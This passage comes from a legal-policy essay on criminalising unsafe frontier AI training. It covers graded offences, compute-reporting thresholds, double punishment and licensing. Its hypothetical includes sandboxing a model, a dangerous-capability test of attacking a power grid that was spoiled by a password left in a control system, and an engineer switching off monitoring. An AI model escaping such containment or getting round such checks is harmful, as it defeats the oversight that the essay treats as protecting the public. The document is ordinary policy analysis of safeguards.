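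Economists call the solution marginal deterrence, which means punishing each further wrong enough that offenders are better off stopping than continuing. The graded statute does this by adding one penalty on 1 March and another on 10 November, so managers who broke the law in January still have a strong reason not to release the model.

Deterrence also requires some chance of detection. The developer could be liable on 1 January without any official knowing about the run until the product launch. The Romney bill would have required owners to report data centres to the government if their theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second. The hypothetical run averages about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second. If the chips worked at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a data centre with a maximum of about 7.2 × 10^19 could carry out the run without having to be reported.

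ControlAI's proposed threshold for data centres is 10^17 operations per second, a thousandth of the figure in the Romney bill, so its regulator would know about this data centre. Its draft bill would also let inspectors enter the premises and test the model without the company watching. These powers would probably do more than a longer prison sentence to stop the run before March.

The real proposals would treat this developer very differently. Under the Romney bill, it could owe about $310 million in civil fines if its breaches lasted until November, but would have committed no crime unless the government had prohibited the release. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, training without ever applying for a permit would apparently be a misdemeanour. Under ControlAI's draft, the developer's managers might face a life sentence from 1 March if ministers had prescribed the missing safeguards.

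### What if the finished model is harmless?

Now suppose the test on 1 March was misleading because someone had left a password in the copy of the control system. The company repeats the test properly in early May and finds that the finished model cannot attack a power grid.

The completion-only and release-only statutes would not apply, because each requires a model that is actually dangerous. The start-only statute would still apply, because the managers knowingly trained a very large model without safeguards and did not know how it would turn out. They were lucky that it was not dangerous, and a one-year maximum is reasonable for that conduct, but a 15-year maximum would not be.

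Under the graded statute, the managers would be guilty of the first and second offences but not the third. The second applies because they left a checkpoint unsecured for two months after it had failed a test. They did not know the alarm was false, so convicting them is defensible, though it may seem harsh. The judge should still impose a much lighter sentence than if the danger had been real.

The result changes if the company releases the model without repeating the test. The managers would then believe they were releasing a dangerous model. Under the Model Penal Code, an attempt depends on the facts as the accused believed them to be, so the managers might be guilty of attempting the release offence even though the model was harmless.

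### Can the law punish the same project twice?

In the original case, the developer commits all three offences, and a manager involved throughout faces a combined maximum of 21 years. The defence would probably object that this is one project and deserves one punishment.

American law generally allows separate convictions if each offence requires proof of a fact that the other does not. The Supreme Court applied this test in *Blockburger v. United States* (1932) to a man whose single sale of morphine broke two rules, one on packaging and one on written orders. He received five years for each offence.

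The first and third offences easily pass this test because only the first requires missing safeguards during training and only the third requires a release. The second offence overlaps more with the third, because both can involve the same failed test. If a company fails to secure a model and then publishes its weights, the publication is itself a failure to secure them. Legislators should provide that a manager cannot be sentenced twice for that act.

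Separate punishments are fairer when the accused made a new decision before each further crime. The managers decided to start without safeguards in January, to ignore the checkpoint in March and to launch in November. They could have stopped at each point, and each later decision exposed more people to danger. In the *Blockburger* sale, by contrast, one decision produced two crimes.

Counting days as separate offences is harder to justify. Under ControlAI's draft, a person who continues a forbidden activity commits the offence again each day. This works well for fines, because stopping early saves money. But under the graded statute, 120 days of unsafe training could in theory become 120 offences, each with a one-year maximum. English judges must keep the total sentence proportionate, and US federal sentencing guidelines group closely related charges. Even so, the statute should limit daily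 counting to fines and allow only one prison term for each stage.

Multiple charges also give prosecutors more power in plea negotiations. They could threaten to charge an engineer with all three offences, then offer to drop two in return for a guilty plea, even though the engineer might have a good defence to each. Limiting prison to people who had the authority to stop the run or the launch would reduce this danger, but managers would still face it.

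### Does a licence give officials control over research?

A licence requirement would make the first offence easier to prove. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company carried out a large training run without a licence and knew the facts that made one necessary. Without the requirement, the parties might argue about whether a test of the sandbox was thorough enough. Inspectors would also learn about the run before it started.

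The idea still has support in Britain. Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament in September had called for licensing of advanced AI.

The burden on developers depends on what officials may consider. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, three officials chosen at random would have decided each application, normally within 60 days. They would have scored it on matters such as whether the developer had a theory of how the model's abilities would develop, and could also have considered the developer's reputation. A developer that wanted to add features to the system would have needed a new training permit. Three such applications in a year, at 60 days each, would have meant about half the year spent waiting.

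Zvi supported the bill's general aims but worried that a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. Officials might favour established companies or punish a founder the government disliked. That fear is realistic, given how abruptly the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Zvi also saw why officials might need discretion. A hostile company can satisfy the wording of a technical rule while defeating its purpose, so a law that used only fixed rules would have to be stricter for everyone.

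Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission before speaking. American courts have given computer code some protection as speech, but they have not settled whether this covers a training run. The objection is stronger against a permit to publish weights than against a duty to test a sandbox, because the duty restricts how a company works rather than what it may tell people.

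The Center for AI Policy later changed its approach, and its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. This could reduce political favouritism, although auditors who depend on a few large customers have their own reasons to be lenient.

Legislators could also limit what the licence covers. Officials would have to grant it to any company that had the listed safeguards, give reasons for a refusal and decide within 30 days. If they missed the deadline, the company could start. Officials could reject an application because the sandbox was faulty, but not because they considered the research unwise. This would give up some protection, because they would need an emergency order to stop a well-contained run whose goal alarmed them.

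An annual licence for the company would interfere even less than a licence for each training run. The company could change its research plans without asking permission, as long as it kept its safeguards in place. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not argue for licensing, but they recommend regulating large developers rather than individual models. Annual spending on AI research could determine which companies are covered. This would avoid some questions about measuring computing power, such as whether to count the same operations twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint.

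An annual inspection could miss an engineer who switches off the monitoring for one run, so the law would still need the first offence. A spending threshold would exclude a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. That company might reasonably be exempt from the licence, but knowingly releasing a model that has failed the tests should still be a crime.
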